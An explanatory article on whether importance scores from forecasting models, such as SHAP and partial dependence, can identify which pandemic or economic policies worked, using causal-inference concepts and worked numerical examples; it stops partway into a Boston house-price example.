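# Can explanations of a forecasting model show which policies worked? Feature importance and causal effects

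## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A forecasting model is a program that learns from past records to predict an outcome, such as next week's infections or next month's inflation, from other quantities, called inputs. Many of these models are too complicated for a person to read directly, so analysts run a second program that gives each input an importance score, which measures how much the model's predictions or accuracy depend on it, and ranks the inputs by score. The most common such tool, SHAP, divides each prediction among the inputs. Some inputs may be policy variables, which record whether or how strongly a policy was in force, and some researchers have read the ranking of these variables as a ranking of how well the policies worked. Whether that reading is justified is a question for causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen under a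 different course of action.

### A ranking of pandemic measures

In *An Investigation of COVID-19 Spreading Factors with Explainable AI Techniques*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried to find out which public health measures did most to slow the virus. They covered 18 countries and regions, including Italy, Singapore, Hubei and California, from 22 January to 2 April 2020. For each place, they looked up when seven measures began: government advocacy, public mask use, school closure, city lockdown, mass testing, an international travel ban and contact tracing.

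Their outcome was the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. Nobody observes R directly, so they calculated it from case counts, dividing each day's new cases by a weighted sum of the cases on earlier days. They based the weights on the time from one infection to the next, which they assumed averaged seven days everywhere.

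This gave them 800 rows, each listing the new cases, temperature, humidity and number of days since each measure had begun for one place on one day. The row for Guangdong on 8 February has an R of 0.72, 53 new cases, 16 days of lockdown, 18 days of contact tracing and no travel ban. They sorted the day counts into five bands, with 15 days or more as the top band, and trained classifiers to predict whether R in a row was above 1, and then whether it was above 2. They kept a tenth of the rows out of training to test the classifiers. On those rows, precision (the share of positive predictions that were right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the classifier found) were between 0.66 and 0.94, depending on the classifier and the threshold.

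To explain the classifications, the researchers computed the one or two most influential inputs for each of the 228 rows with R below 1 and the 435 rows with R below 2. They did this once with SHAP and once with ECPI, a method that looks for a subset of the inputs from which the same classification follows. In the Guangdong row, SHAP selected contact tracing and lockdown, while ECPI selected lockdown and mask use. Counted over all the rows, lockdown and contact tracing that had been running for at least 15 days ranked highest at both thresholds. Masks and mass testing ranked well below them, followed by school closure, travel bans and government advocacy. Humidity played no part.

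Fan and colleagues concluded that city lockdown and contact tracing were the two most effective measures, and they advised governments about to lift lockdowns to develop contact tracing that protects privacy. To get from the counts to their conclusion, they explicitly assumed that the models "serve as surrogates to the real world", so that explaining the models' classifications would identify the effective measures.

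They also stated three limitations. The results apply to those places in those ten weeks, and are only indicative elsewhere. "Contact tracing" and "mass testing" probably meant different things in different countries, so readers should take the findings qualitatively. And R is an estimate. For Beijing in January they calculated a value above 2, while another team had found one close to 0.5. In an appendix they add that the reliability of the explanations depends on the quality of the models, which is why they report the test scores. None of these caveats concerns the surrogate premise.

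The approach soon spread to economics. In *An Investigation of the Impact of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (2021), Liu, Fu and colleagues, including Fan, applied SHAP to a model of nine exchange rates against the US dollar. The model's inputs included lockdown rules and economic support policies. The team interpreted a larger SHAP contribution as a larger influence on the currency market, and offered the results as guidance for governments.

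Other users of the tool are more careful. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026), which describes a machine-learning imitation of the large models used to explore climate policy, warns that SHAP values indicate associations and not causal relationships. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, calls the causal reading a pervasive failure. The sentences it collected from published papers include "Feature i is more important than feature j for the underlying phenomenon."

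### Prediction, explanation and intervention

Suppose a health ministry has a model that forecasts weekly infections, and one of its inputs is whether schools are closed. The ministry could ask for a prediction of next week's infections. It could also ask how much the forecast depends on the school input. A post-hoc explanation answers that question by describing how the trained model uses its inputs. Analysts compute it after training, without changing the model. Or the ministry could ask how many infections there would be if it closed the schools, compared with leaving them open. This last question is about an intervention, and the ministry has to answer it before deciding whether to close schools.

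An excellent answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, give the example of an algorithm that forecasts which patients with heart failure will die within five years. An earlier hospital stay may well be a strong predictor of death, but that is no reason to keep patients out of hospital. The paper explains that prediction needs only a large dataset, an algorithm that maps inputs to outputs, and a measure of its performance. Answering a causal question also requires knowledge of how the system works, and no score computed from observational data can show whether that knowledge is right. Test accuracy of the kind Fan and colleagues reported is therefore evidence about prediction, not about causal effects.

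Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, call it target substitution when an analyst replaces a hard question with one that is easier to compute. In their example, which is close to the ministry's, someone asks whether a treatment reduces deaths, and an AI system fits a predictive model and reports a variable's importance.

An input's importance and its causal effect can differ greatly. This is easiest to see in simulated data, where the researcher sets the causes and so knows the true effects. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) built several small datasets this way and compared each input's SHAP importance with the effect of changing it. One input was caused by the outcome, as hospital admissions are caused by infections. Its importance was high, though changing it would not have changed the outcome. Another input had a large effect, but only through a second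 input that was also given to the model, and its importance was low.

A similar pattern appears in real data, although the effects there are estimates and so less certain. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) found that the local level of food prices had the highest SHAP importance of any input but no detectable effect on the probability of a crisis three months later. Drought events, a weak predictor, raised that probability by an estimated 4.6 percentage points in one of the study's data sources.

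### What a causal effect is

Let P be 1 where a policy is in force and 0 where it is not, and let Y be the outcome. Every place has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the policy and Y(0) without it. If the outcome is R and the policy is lockdown, Italy's Y(1) in late March 2020 is the R it had under lockdown. Its Y(0) is the R it would have had without one, which nobody can ever observe. The causal effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0).

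Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes the same quantity with an operator called do():

E[Y | do(P = 1)] − E[Y | do(P = 0)]

Here E stands for an average, and do(P = 1) means that someone puts the policy in force everywhere, whatever would otherwise have decided it. Pearl defines do() using a set of equations, one for each variable, that describe how each variable gets its value. Applying do(P = 1) replaces the equation for P with P = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Without the do(), E[Y | P = 1] is the average outcome in the places that had the policy. Forecasting models learn averages like this one, usually given many inputs at once.

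Suppose there are 200 cities, half dense and half sparse. The virus spreads faster in dense cities, which are also more likely to close their schools. Among cities of the same type, which ones close their schools is random.

| | Cities that closed schools | R with schools closed | Cities that kept schools open | R with schools open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 80 | 1.8 | 20 | 2.0 |
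| Sparse | 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 1.2 |

The 100 cities with closed schools have an average R of 1.64, and the 100 with open schools have an average of 1.36. A forecaster who knows only whether a city's schools are closed should therefore predict a higher R if they are. But closing schools lowers R by 0.2 in both types of city. The average would be 1.4 if all 200 cities closed their schools and 1.6 if none did, so the causal effect is −0.2, while the difference that helps the forecaster is +0.28.

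### Causal graphs

Density is a confounder here, a variable that affects both the policy and the outcome. Analysts record such roles in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. The graph for the cities has arrows from density to school closure, from density to R, and from school closure to R. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) also requires the graph to include every common cause of any two variables on it. Pearl points out that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one, which could be zero.

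A mediator is a variable through which the policy affects the outcome. Closing schools reduces contact among children, and less contact means fewer infections, so contact is a mediator. An analyst who compares only places with equal contact among children will miss this part of the effect.

A collider is a variable that two others affect. If a government sends emergency money to any district that has closed its schools or has many infections, the money is a collider. Any funded district with open schools must have qualified by having many infections. To an analyst who looks only at funded districts, closure will therefore look protective even if it has no effect on infections. Pearl gives an example with two fair coins. The tosses are independent, but once someone reveals that at least one coin came up tails, a head on one coin means a tail on the other.

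Correlations alone cannot show which of these roles a variable plays. People often describe a confounder as something associated with both the policy and the outcome, but as Pearl notes, a mediator also fits that description. Hernán and colleagues show how this can mislead, using the example of smoking in pregnancy. Birthweight is strongly associated with both maternal smoking and infant death, so an algorithm that selects variables by association will adjust for it. But smoking itself lowers birthweight. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, so a careless analyst could conclude that smoking protects them.

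### Identification and estimation

If nobody had recorded the density of the 200 cities, the analyst would have only two columns, school closure and R. The average R would be 1.64 in cities that closed their schools and 1.36 in cities that did not. Exactly the same data could come from the world described above, in which closing schools lowers R by 0.2, or from a world in which cities closed their schools at random and closure raised the average R by 0.28.

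This is a failure of identification, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions would not determine the effect even with unlimited observations. In Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution of observed data also agree on the quantity. Sosa and Betancourt prove that when this condition fails, no estimator can converge to the correct value in every such model. Here, an estimator behaves the same way in both worlds because it uses only the data, so it cannot settle on −0.2 in one and +0.28 in the other. The analyst needs different information, such as a record of density together with the assumption that nothing else affects both closure and R. More cities, a better algorithm or a more capable AI system would not help. If the cities had drawn lots to decide who closed, the analyst would not have needed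 density, because random assignment removes confounding even when the confounders are unknown.

Estimation comes after identification. It involves choosing the calculation that makes the best use of data from a limited number of cities, and working out how precisely those data determine the effect. Machine learning can help a great deal with this. But identifying an effect from observational data always requires assumptions that the same data cannot test, which Pearl treats as a general rule for causal claims.

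### The question stated precisely

Suppose a model forecasts an outcome Y from inputs that include a policy variable P, and P gets a high importance score. When does that score support the claim that the policy affected Y?

The weakest meaning of "moved the outcome" is that the difference between do(P = 1) and do(P = 0) is not zero. A government would also want to know the sign of the difference, but an importance score often measures only the size of an input's contribution. Fan and colleagues make a stronger claim when they conclude that lockdown and contact tracing were the most effective of seven measures. It means that both lowered R, and by more than any of the other five did, which requires putting seven causal effects in the right order. Because "moved" is in the past tense, the claim is about the places that adopted the policy. The policy's effect there is the average of Y(1) − Y(0)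 over those places alone, which can differ from the average over all places if governments tended to adopt the policy where it worked best.

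## What importance scores measure

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives at least three things people may mean when they call an input important, taken from a 2002 paper by Jiang and Owen. The first is that changing the input makes a large difference to the model's prediction. The second is that the model predicts less accurately without the information in the input. The third is that the outcome itself would change if someone changed that variable in the world and held the others fixed. Zhao and Hastie add that only the third, causality, is about science, while the others are about prediction. The third meaning is still narrower than the causal effect written with do(), because holding every other variable fixed excludes any effect a policy has through a mediator.

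Common importance scores measure how much a variable influences a model's predictions or contributes to its accuracy. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, point out that an algorithm might depend heavily on a variable known to have no causal effect, and that a good importance score should reveal this dependence. Such a score would be correct, but it would not measure the variable's causal effect.

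The 200 cities from the earlier example show what each tool computes. Suppose a model has learned the table exactly, so it predicts an R that is 0.2 lower where schools are closed and 0.8 higher in dense cities. For simplicity, suppose also that every city's actual R equals the prediction.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one of its inputs carries no information. The procedure, as scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* sets it out for users of that machine-learning library, begins with the model's accuracy score s on some dataset. The analyst then shuffles the column for input j, so that each row gets another row's value, and leaves the other columns and the outcome alone. Without retraining the model, the analyst computes its score again, and repeats the shuffle K times to average out luck:

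importance of j = s − (1/K) Σₖ sₖ,ⱼ

Here sₖ,ⱼ is the score after the k-th shuffle of column j. In the library's example, a model trained on a diabetes dataset accounts for about 36% of the variation in the outcome, and shuffling body mass index lowers that share by about 18 percentage points.

In the cities, the model's average error is zero before any shuffling. Shuffling the school column gives half of the cities, on average, the wrong school status. The prediction for each of these is off by 0.2, so the average error rises to 0.1. Shuffling only density raises the error from zero to 0.4, because density makes a difference of 0.8. So density ranks first and school closure second. Closure would get the same score of 0.1 if it raised R by 0.2 instead of lowering it.

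Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the ratio of the model's expected error with the input scrambled to its ordinary expected error, instead of the difference between the two. A ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means the error doesn't change. They call this ratio "model reliance" to make clear that it concerns a prediction model. Other models that predict almost equally well may rely on quite different inputs, and a ranking from a single model doesn't show how much reliance varies among them. They therefore also propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is close to that of a reference model.

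The score also depends on the accuracy measure and the model. According to scikit-learn's documentation, an input with low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one. If the model can recover most of the shuffled information from a correlated input, its accuracy hardly falls. The documentation includes an example from a breast cancer dataset in which every input looks unimportant for this reason, and the same can happen to policies that governments introduce together. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attributions* makes a related criticism of importance scores in general. Two inputs may predict the outcome only in combination, or one may partly substitute for the other, and a single number per input doesn't separate these cases from what the input contributes alone.

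### Partial dependence

Partial dependence is the model's average prediction when one input has a chosen value and the others keep their observed values. To compute it for a policy variable P, the analyst takes all n rows of the data, overwrites P with the value p in every row, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the predictions:

PD(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(p, cᵢ)

Here g is the model and cᵢ stands for the other inputs in row i. The analyst repeats this for each value of p and plots the results.

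Partial dependence compares the model's average prediction with every city's schools set to closed, which is 1.4, and with all of them set to open, which is 1.6. Unlike permutation importance, it shows the direction of the difference: closing schools lowers the prediction by 0.2. This equals the causal effect here only because density is the sole confounder and the model has it as an input. Averaging the predictions for only the cities that really closed their schools gives 1.64 instead of 1.4.

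Zhao and Hastie note that if the model is the sum of a function of P and a function of the other inputs, partial dependence recovers the function of P, up to a constant. This property helped motivate the method. Averaging over only the rows that actually had P = p does not recover that function. With a more complicated model, the average can hide differences between rows. For example, the curve is flat for a policy that raises the prediction in half of the rows and lowers it equally in the rest. Analysts can check for this by plotting a separate curve for each row, which is called individual conditional expectation.

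### Shapley values and the SHAP ranking

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group among its members. To explain a prediction, analysts treat the inputs as the members and divide up the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. They first need a function v(S), which gives the model's expected prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. They then add the inputs one at a time, record how much v changes when input i joins, and average that change over every possible order. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), write the result as

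φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

M is the number of inputs, R runs over the M! possible orders of the inputs, and S_R is the set of inputs that come before i in R.

For example, a dense city with closed schools has a predicted R of 1.8. The average prediction over all cities is 1.5, so the difference to divide between closure and density is +0.3. If only the school status is known and density is drawn from the full list of cities, the expected prediction is 1.4. If only density is known, it is 1.9. Closure therefore changes the prediction by −0.1 whether it comes first (from 1.5 to 1.4) or second (from 1.9 to 1.8), so its Shapley value is −0.1. Density gets the remaining +0.4.

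Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions for every possible v. The shares add up to the total. Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares. An input that never changes v gets a share of zero. If v is a weighted sum of two other functions, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares. The calculation takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs have over a million subsets. The SHAP software therefore samples subsets for most kinds of model, and uses a faster exact method for models built from decision trees.

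A ranking needs one number per input, but each input now has a separate Shapley value for every row. The software's global ranking, as the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines it, uses the mean absolute value over the n rows:

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(i)|

In the cities, closure has a value of −0.1 wherever schools are closed and +0.1 wherever they are open. These values average to zero, but averaging absolute values instead gives 0.1 for closure and 0.4 for density, the same figures as permutation importance. Because absolute values have no sign, the ranking doesn't show whether closure raises or lowers the prediction. An analyst can find this out by plotting the individual values against the input.

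The mean absolute value also depends on how common the policy was. Suppose 190 of the 200 cities had closed their schools and closure still lowered the model's prediction by 0.2. Closure would have a value of −0.01 in the 190 cities and +0.19 in the other ten, and its importance would fall from 0.1 to 0.019. A policy's rank by this measure therefore depends partly on how evenly the data are split between places with and without it.

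Shapley values can also be in a different unit from the outcome. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers that predict whether R is above 1. Such a classifier does not output a value of R, so its Shapley values do not divide R among the features. For some common classifiers, the software divides the logarithm of the odds by default.

Computing these Shapley values or partial dependence requires only the trained model and a table of inputs, not the observed outcomes. Permutation importance does compare predictions with outcomes, so on held-out data it can give a low score to an input that the model uses heavily but wrongly. Mean absolute SHAP would give the same input a high score.

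### Two ways to fill in absent inputs

A trained model cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so computing v(S) requires choosing what to put in their place. One option is a fixed reference value for each input, such as zero, but the result can depend strongly on the choice. The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a reference of zero for both, each input gets half of the credit, but if the first input's reference is changed to 1, the second input gets all of it.

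Most SHAP calculations average over many possible values instead. Marginal Shapley values draw the absent inputs independently of the known ones, as the calculation for the dense city did. Conditional Shapley values draw them from the distribution they have when the known inputs take their actual values:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

The two agree if the known and absent inputs are independent, but policy variables rarely are. Suppose, for example, that the model is f = x₂, which does not use x₁. Both inputs are standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and the row to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1. The average prediction is 0 and this prediction is 1, so the credit to divide between the inputs is 1.

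| Known inputs | Marginal v | Conditional v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the row for x₁. The marginal version draws x₂ as though x₁ were unknown, so the expected prediction stays at 0. In the conditional version, knowing that x₁ = 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.9, so the expected prediction also rises to 0.9.

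The two inputs can be added in either order. In the marginal version, x₁ contributes nothing in either order, so the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. In the conditional version, x₁ contributes 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it gets an average of 0.45, almost half of the credit, even though the model ignores it. The other input, x₂, contributes 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, an average of 0.55.

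Chen and colleagues show the same thing with survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal value was zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it still got a share of the credit because it is correlated with inputs the model does use.

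### The dispute over which version is right

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, their software approximated them with marginal expectations, which they justified by assuming that the inputs were independent. Other researchers then tried to improve on the approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that marginal expectations were the right quantity to use, and that these efforts therefore went in the wrong direction.

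Their argument starts from the question that an explanation should answer, which they take to be how the inputs of an algorithm affect its output. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. In ordinary use these are identical, but nothing prevents an analyst from feeding in something else. Suppose the analyst sets the inputs in S to chosen values and does not interfere with the rest. The rest then keep their usual joint distribution, since typing a number into one column does not alter another. In Pearl's notation,

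E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

and this is the marginal v(S). The conditional version answers a question about observing x_S instead, and so lets in whatever x_S happens to be correlated with. Janzing and colleagues also explain how an unused input can get credit when Shapley's conditions seem to forbid it. The conditions are about v, and the conditional v really does change when x₁ joins, even though f does not depend on x₁.

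They support this with experiments on linear models, where they define an input's correct contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional ones, both in simulated data and in measurements from smartphone sensors. But Chen and colleagues note that, for a linear model, this formula gives exactly the marginal Shapley value. The experiments were therefore almost bound to favor marginal values. They do show how far apart the two versions can be, but the case for the marginal version rests on the argument about inputs and outputs.

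The main objection to marginal values is that they require predictions for combinations of inputs that never occur. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the marginal calculation includes cases where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, although −1 is more than four standard deviations from the average of x₂ when x₁ is 1. This is harmless when the model is a known formula, but if the model was fitted to data that contained no such cases, its predictions for them may be almost anything. Mase and colleagues give examples of what mixing rows can produce, such as people who finished high school before they were born, and patients whose lowest oxygen level is above their average. Permutation importance and partial dependence have the same weakness. Mase and colleagues propose a version of the Shapley value that compares only real observations. They count it as an advantage that this version can give credit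 to a variable the model doesn't use, for instance in an audit for racial bias, where the algorithm may never have had race as an input.

Chen and colleagues, who include both Lundberg and Lee, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal values for explaining the model and conditional values for learning about the data, and they test this advice on one case of each.

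The researchers illustrate the case for explaining the model with a loan applicant whom a bank has refused. The applicant wants to know what to change to get a different answer from that bank's model. Using data from an online lender, the researchers trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and reset up to ten to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, because changing an input that the model does not use cannot change its prediction.

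Their example of learning about the data is the search for genes that determine how a cancer responds to drugs. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise, so that they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only one or a few of a group of correlated inputs. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one did, because it assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped but that were correlated with those it kept. The marginal ranking did about as well when the researchers switched to a model that spreads weight over correlated inputs. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

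The gene experiment is the closest that either paper comes to asking which policies worked, but it gives little support for using conditional values to answer that question. The genes were to be tested further in a laboratory, so it did no great harm if the ranking included some that merely accompanied a real cause, whereas a government has no such second stage. All 40 causes were also among the inputs, and the simulated response depended on nothing else except noise. Conditional values are "true to the data" in the sense that they reflect its correlations, which can give a policy's effect the wrong sign. For the dense city with closed schools, the conditional Shapley value of closure is +0.05, although closing schools lowers both the model's prediction and the real R by 0.2. The value is positive because closed schools are a sign of a dense city.

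### What "interventional" SHAP intervenes on

Marginal Shapley values are now widely called interventional. The documentation for SHAP's tree explainer uses this name and describes the method as handling dependence between inputs by "the rules dictated by causal inference", citing Janzing and colleagues. Since version 0.47, the explainer uses this method if the analyst supplies a background dataset. Otherwise it uses a method that follows the training examples down the branches of each tree, which the taxonomy classes as conditional. If a study mentions only "SHAP values", readers therefore cannot tell which kind it used.

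A method described as interventional and based on causal inference estimates the effect of an intervention on the model, which an analyst could mistake for the effect of an intervention in the real world. Janzing and colleagues say their analysis is "only about causality of this technical input / output system", and their Y is the output of that system, not a property of the outside world. They need no causal graph of the real variables because the inputs cause the output however those variables are related.

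Suppose the analyst has no record of density and trains a model on school closure alone. Changing the input from open to closed then raises the prediction by 0.28, and the interventional Shapley value of closure is +0.14 in every city that closed its schools. These figures describe the model exactly, but closing the schools in an actual city still lowers its R by 0.2. The analyst has changed only the model's input, and recalculating the Shapley values can't add the density data that the model never had. A separate family of Shapley values uses a causal graph, and whoever draws the graph supplies the missing causal information.

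Zhao and Hastie describe a real model with the same problem. A rule-learning algorithm found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The hospitals had a policy of sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. An interventional explanation of that model would correctly show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but sending asthmatics home on that basis would be dangerous.

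Mase and colleagues note that it is much easier to intervene on a model than on the world. An analyst can find out what changing an input would do to the model's output by running the model again, while finding out about the world usually means collecting data there. They add that most causal studies start from a cause and estimate its effects, while an importance score starts from a result and divides the credit among possible causes. That division may have no single right answer. If a candidate loses by 10,000 votes and ten separate issues each took away more votes than that, nobody can say which issue decided the election.

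*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three causal misreadings and says that a standard attribution method supports none of them without strong additional assumptions about how the data arose.

A positive share for an input does not mean that the prediction would have been negative without it, so the share does not show that the input caused the prediction to be positive. Rejecting any causal reading may be too strict for marginal values, because the inputs do cause the model's output, and Janzing and colleagues need no assumption about the data to say so.

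A Shapley value measures how much an input contributes to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Reading it as the change in the prediction from raising the input by one unit is a mistake, even as a description of the model. In a linear model, an input at its mean has a Shapley value of zero however large its coefficient is. In the cities example, switching the school input from open to closed changes the prediction by −0.2, twice the Shapley value of −0.1.

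The remaining one treats a higher score as greater importance for the underlying phenomenon. Fan and colleagues took this step when they went from ranking inputs to ranking policies. The step would be valid only if the model's prediction responded to each policy input as the outcome responds to the policy itself. Even then, the ranking would depend on how many places had adopted each policy.

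## When an explanation equals a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie worked out when a model's prediction changes with a policy input exactly as the outcome changes with the policy. They started from a match between two formulas, which they call a curious coincidence. Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence in 2001 as a way to plot what a complicated model had learned, and his formula is the same as one that Pearl published in 1993 for calculating a causal effect from observational data.

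### The two formulas

Let P be the policy variable, C all the other inputs and g the model. Over a whole population, partial dependence is

PD(p) = Σ_c g(p, c) Pr(C = c)

and Pearl's back-door adjustment formula is

E[Y | do(P = p)] = Σ_c E[Y | P = p, C = c] Pr(C = c)

Friedman's formula differs from Pearl's only in using the model's prediction instead of the true average outcome among places with P = p and C = c. Forecasting models usually estimate that average. Both formulas weight each c by how common it is among all places, not just those with P = p. This is why partial dependence gave 1.4 for closed schools in the 200 cities instead of 1.64.

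Pearl's formula is valid if C satisfies the back-door criterion. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a back-door path from P to Y is one that begins with an arrow into P. The criterion has two parts:

1. P does not affect any variable in C, directly or indirectly.
2. C blocks every back-door path between P and Y.

Holding a variable M fixed blocks a path if the path runs through M in one direction (A → M → B) or if M affects both of its neighbors on the path (A ← M → B). If M is a collider (A → M ← B), the path is already blocked, and holding M or anything it affects fixed can open it. In the cities, the only back-door path is school closure ← density → R, and holding density fixed blocks it.

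Adjusting for an obvious confounder is not always enough. The following pandemic example has the same structure as one of Zhao and Hastie's graphs. Crowded hospitals make a government more likely to impose a lockdown and also raise deaths, so crowding is a confounder. Suppose also that cautious governments have less crowded hospitals and lock down sooner, and that an older population fills hospitals and dies at a higher rate. Crowding is then also a collider, because both caution and age affect it. Adjusting for crowding alone opens a path from lockdown through caution and age to deaths, so the analyst must also adjust for caution or age.

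### Deriving the equality

E[Y | do(P = p)]

(1) = Σ_c E[Y | do(P = p), C = c] Pr(C = c | do(P = p))

(2) = Σ_c E[Y | do(P = p), C = c] Pr(C = c)

(3) = Σ_c E[Y | P = p, C = c] Pr(C = c)

(4) ≈ Σ_c g(p, c) Pr(C = c)

(5) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ g(p, cᵢ)

Line 1 follows from ordinary probability, since the overall average is the sum of the averages within each group c, weighted by the group's share of the total. Line 2 uses the first part of the criterion. If the policy doesn't affect C, putting it in force everywhere doesn't change the group sizes. Line 3 uses the second part. If C blocks every back-door path, places with the same c that did and did not adopt the policy differ systematically only in the policy and its consequences, so observing P = p within a group has the same implications for Y as setting P to p. *cc-Shapley* (2026) proves a version of the formula with the same two steps, citing rules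 2 and 3 of Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for removing do() from an expression.

Line 4 replaces the true average with the model's prediction, and line 5 replaces the population with the n rows of data. The result is the partial dependence that software computes, so PD(1) − PD(0) estimates the causal effect of the policy.

### What has to be true

Line 3 requires the inputs to block every back-door path, including any through causes that nobody measured. This is hard to meet when governments respond to the outcome. The choice of inputs can even change the sign of a coefficient. In a job-training dataset in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the coefficient of training on earnings is about −8,506 without any controls and +1,068 with all of them.

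Line 4 requires the model to be close to the true conditional average, which a good test score does not guarantee for every input. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model on data from 398 cars and plotted how predicted fuel economy depended on acceleration. The dependence was small, and its trend differed between the models. In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) on simulated data in which the true effect was a straight line. When the inputs included the confounder, the partial dependence curves followed the line fairly well in the middle of the range but flattened at the ends, where there were few observations.

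The data must also have overlap, meaning that in comparable circumstances the policy was sometimes in force and sometimes not. Suppose all 100 dense cities had closed their schools. The software would still compute PD(0) by averaging predictions for all 200 cities, but half of those predictions would be for dense cities with open schools, which do not appear in the training data.

This requirement conflicts with the need to block back-door paths. Adding variables makes it more plausible that researchers have dealt with confounding, but each addition makes overlap harder to satisfy, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) argue in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. With enough variables, few places are comparable to any other.

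The policy also has to be well defined. Zhao (2024) lists this assumption as consistency in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*. "P = 1" should refer to one policy, and a place's outcome should depend on its own policy and not on its neighbours'. If contact tracing is a phone app in one country and a staff of interviewers in another, do(P = 1) does not describe a specific action a government could take.

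### From partial dependence to SHAP

The result carries over to marginal SHAP values if the policy enters the model additively:

g(p, c) = h(p) + k(c)

Here h depends only on the policy and k only on the other inputs. Learning the policy's value then changes the expected prediction by h(p) − E[h(P)], whichever inputs are already known. Averaging over all orders of adding the inputs leaves this unchanged, so

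φ_P = h(p) − E[h(P)] = PD(p) − E[PD(P)]

The SHAP curve is the partial dependence curve shifted so that its average is zero. In the cities, the SHAP values of −0.1 for closed schools and +0.1 for open ones therefore differ by the causal effect.

*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) proves a corresponding result for boosted trees, a popular type of model that adds up many small decision trees. The SHAP curve matches the partial dependence curve up to a constant for any input that the model treats additively, even if the other inputs interact with each other. This holds for both methods in the SHAP tree explainer. Mayer fitted a model to synthetic insurance claims and allowed interactions among all but two of the inputs. The SHAP and partial dependence curves were parallel only for those two inputs.

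An analyst can therefore force a policy variable to be additive while letting the controls interact freely with each other. But if the policy works better in some places than in others, this restriction makes the model a worse approximation of the truth. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes additivity as an unrealistic expectation in practice.

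If closing schools instead lowers R by 0.3 in dense cities and by 0.1 in sparse ones, and the model has learned this interaction, partial dependence still gives the right average effect, −0.2. But the SHAP values for closed and open schools differ by −0.25 in dense cities and −0.15 in sparse ones, rather than by the true effects of −0.3 and −0.1. This happens because marginal SHAP divides an interaction equally among the inputs involved, as *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) shows, so density gets half the credit for the difference in effect between the two types of city.

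Even with an additive model, the ranking itself is not a list of effects. If a share q of places has the policy, its mean absolute SHAP value is

2q(1 − q) × |effect|

An analyst who knows q can therefore work out the size of the effect from the score.

### Air pollution and house prices in Boston

Zhao and Hastie applied their result to a well-known dataset of 506 areas in and around Boston, which Harrison and Rubinfeld had collected for a 1978 study of how much people would pay for clean air. The outcome is the median house price, and the input of interest is the concentration of nitrogen oxides. Other inputs include crime, the number of rooms, the age of the houses and the distance to employment centres.

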